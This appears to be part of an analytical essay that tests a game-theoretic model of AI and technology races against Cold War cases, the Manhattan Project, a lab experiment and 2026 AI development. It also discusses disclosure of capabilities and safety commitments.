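When information is public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that an infinitely decisive race is riskier than one close to a coin toss. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply with decisiveness, m, at first, then falls slightly once m passes 20.

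## Do past races, experiments and AI development today fit the model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four Cold War races, one for each combination of gap (small or large) and information (private or public). They rate how much risk the laggard took in each race.

| Race | Gap | Information | Laggard's risk | What "risk" means here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet long-range missiles | Large | Private | High | A rapid arms build-up |
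| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low | A weapons race and retaliation |
| Space race after Sputnik | Small | Public | High | A hurried programme |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Small | Private | Low | Isolation or retaliation |

All four ratings agree with what Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say the model predicts. But they give no rule for choosing the cases or measuring the gaps, and they include no case that fails to fit, so the cases illustrate the model rather than test it. In all four, "risk" means something different from what it means in the model, which is a deployment that goes wrong and harms both sides equally.

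The ratings also cover laggards. In the model, when bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, a wide gap makes the leader more careful but doesn't make the laggard much more careful. So if enmity is high, the low rating for laggards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't follow from the model.

### The cases one by one

In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took risks because it believed it was weak. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so nearly all of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Some of those missiles must have been on order already, but in the model a leader that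 discovers a wide gap should become more careful. The build-up also involved stockpiling a known type of weapon, and Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish that kind of arms race from the races they study.

The space race fits better. The United States learned from Sputnik in October 1957 that it was close behind the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had let slip. One launch failed that December and another succeeded in January. The failure did not harm the Soviet Union, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the overall risk was probably lower than in many other technology races, and cite the Challenger disaster, which happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon.

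These two cases also overlap, because they involve the same rivals in the same years and Sputnik flew on a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile. The launch therefore revealed something about missiles too, which makes it hard to classify one race as having private information and a large gap, and the other as having public information and a small gap.

The treaty case concerns states such as Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but did not. Emery-Xu and colleagues say racing would have been futile because everyone knew how far behind these states were. But the treaty also offered civilian nuclear technology, and a state that broke it risked retaliation. The model includes neither of these, and it doesn't let a state stay out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this last limit in their conclusion and suggest a model with entry costs to explain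 why most states never started a nuclear weapons programme.

South Africa secretly completed its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. The article wrongly calls the first one thermonuclear, when South Africa built simple fission bombs of the same general type as the Hiroshima bomb. This mistake doesn't affect the argument, but the article also claims that the gap between South Africa and its rivals was small, and that problem does. The gap was enormous if the rivals were the two superpowers, which had thousands of warheads, and South Africa was the leader if they were its neighbours. Secrecy may well have spared South Africa isolation, but that is little evidence on whether secrecy makes a dangerous technology safer.

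### The Manhattan Project

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. The upper figure appears to be an estimate for natural uranium, so the range probably overstates the disagreement. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Its spending on the project reached 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944. It went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

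The Manhattan Project is the one case in which people weighed victory against a disaster for everyone. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life. Compton later set a limit of about three in a million on the chance of a catastrophe, and the project continued when the calculated probability was slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the probability so exactly.

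But enmity rose along with decisiveness, because the United States entered the war in December 1941. The last part of this history fits the model poorly, because Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play online as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The main regressions cover 338 participants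 and 2,888 decisions.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

This race is as decisive as possible, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Suppose it lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect about 99. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7.

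Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. People chose Unsafe no less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Unsafe play was more common at 10 percent, but the researchers added that group later.

They then searched the data for other patterns. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival had done so, although this effect just misses statistical significance in the type of analysis they had registered (p = 0.057). The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result is significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and 0.113). The estimates are reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those ahead more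 likely to choose it again.

The experiment does not test what happens when capabilities become known. Every player could see the rival's last move, accumulated risk and position, so there was no comparison group without that information. The players also had no capabilities. They started level, and a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas the model's disaster hurts both sides. The experiment is more relevant to the model's condition that a state takes less care when its rival takes less care.

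*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that leading language models use more extreme and less varied strategies than people do in the same kind of race.

### What AI rivals know about each other

AI development in 2026 doesn't match any of the three information scenarios. Anyone can test the models that developers release, but not the ones they keep for internal use, and official claims are too vague to show how capable those are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump as saying that the United States is leading China, without saying by how much. They argue that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, and that rivals are likely to disagree about the balance of power. In the model, a state either knows its rival's capability exactly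 or knows only the range it comes from. It never holds a confident but mistaken estimate like the US Air Force's in 1957.

Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The model excludes this possibility because both states always compete in it. If the United States wrongly believes that China is racing, it may take unnecessary risks to win.

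Even an accurate estimate of the gap in months would not be enough, because the model measures capability in units of what a state gains by giving up all its precautions. If full precautions delay a developer by three months, a three-month lead is a gap of 1, and the leader can take full precautions without falling behind. If they delay it by a year, the same lead is a gap of only 0.25. With public information, infinite decisiveness and an enmity of 0.9, the leader would then choose a safety level of 0.28.

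Whether AI progress is predictable enough to make the race decisive depends on the goal. Rendall and colleagues describe a field in which more data and computing power have steadily improved performance, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness under those conditions. That suggests the race for the next generation of models is decisive. The case is weaker for superintelligence, because nobody yet knows what it would take to build it. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That argument is now out of date, since many experts expect human-level AI within ten years, according to Rendall and colleagues, and a few think it is already here.

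Some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. In the model's terms, this would lower enmity, not decisiveness. A small advantage could still determine who comes first, but coming second would matter less.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is hard to defend for AI, because several developers deploy powerful systems at the same time. Polborn studies an extreme alternative, in which the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone. A developer that is more careful than its rivals then lowers its chance of winning without making anybody safer. All developers therefore end up equally careless, and how careless they are depends on the one that most wants to win.

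In Polborn's model, more competitors make the race somewhat safer, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner among many rivals. The 2013 model suggests the opposite. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does too, finding that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Both papers are mainly about competition and resources, so they don't settle whether firms should disclose their capabilities.

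### Revealing precautions instead of capabilities

Public information in the model covers capabilities but not precautions, although AI developers could publish their safety practices as well as their test scores.

The model's equations suggest that this would make a large difference. If two equally strong states choose at the same time, with a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9, both choose a safety level of 0.37, and the risk of disaster is 63 percent. If one of them instead commits first to full precautions, visibly and irreversibly, its rival's best reply is a safety level of about 0.80, since the rival can take that much care and still win about three-quarters of the time. The risk of disaster falls to about 15 percent. Even the state that commits first does better, with an expected payoff of 0.30 instead of 0.20, because it still gets some value when its rival wins safely, and its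 own rare wins never end in disaster.

The rival's payoff rises much further, to 0.64, so each state would prefer the other to go first. The first state would also be tempted to break its commitment, because once the rival has settled on 0.80, the first state could raise its payoff to about 0.49 by secretly lowering its safety level to 0.66. Publishing safety practices would therefore help only if rivals could check them and a developer could not quietly abandon them.

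This may be why developers have called for restraint that binds everyone. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, and critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

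A state may also want to reveal its intentions. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is hard because an aggressive state could make the same promise and break it once it had an overwhelming lead. They worry that a country facing such a threat might attack first. The model leaves out this danger, which is greatest when everyone can see that one state is far ahead. That is also when the model's public race is safest. Patell and Guest find that reassurance is easier when the adversary is uncertain about American capabilities and intentions.

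### Bluffs, spies and agreements

States in the model can't choose what to reveal, and they can't bluff or spy. Emery-Xu and colleagues list disclosure and spying among the extensions they would like to see, and they cite an estimate that espionage brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Adding spying would mean changing more than what states know, because stolen knowledge also raises a state's capability, which the model holds fixed.

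The existing formulas show who would gain if both sides' capabilities became public. In the infinitely decisive race at a capability spread of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, openness leaves the average risk of disaster unchanged. But it lowers the expected payoff of the strongest possible state from 0.76 to 0.69, because its rival may turn out to be close behind. The weakest possible state's expected payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.07, because it usually faces a leader that can now take more care. A strong state might therefore refuse a disclosure treaty that a weak one would welcome.

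In the model, states also choose only once, so they can't make a deal and punish whoever breaks it. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, allows for such deals. In its model, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, this can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather race, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share. Sharing can work where simple payments fail, because it preserves the laggard's ability to resume the race if the leader stops cooperating. Neither side has to monitor the other perfectly.

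*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, with Allan Dafoe, studies states that can delay deployment until they understand a technology better. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on a risky version of the technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up, so a close race is not always the most dangerous. In contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a tie is the worst case when information is public. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper about the United States and China, finds that repeated play strengthens the incentive to compete.

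Finally, decisiveness is fixed in the model and both states know its value, although in Emery-Xu and colleagues' own account of the Manhattan Project, decisiveness rises. They suggest that states might also disagree about how decisive a race is. A state could then cut safety because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it doesn't think so itself.

The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues indicates how much decisiveness matters. Two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Technological uncertainty in the model is the inverse of decisiveness (m), so the two levels they compare, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to m = 10 and m = 5. Suppose the states are equally strong and the loser gets nothing. At m = 10, the model's formulas imply that a state whose rival races will pause only if it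 considers a catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. At m = 5, the figure is 2.2. If the rival pauses, the thresholds are only 1.6 and 0.8. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the gap in capability would also make a moratorium easier to sustain, but they have not yet modelled this.
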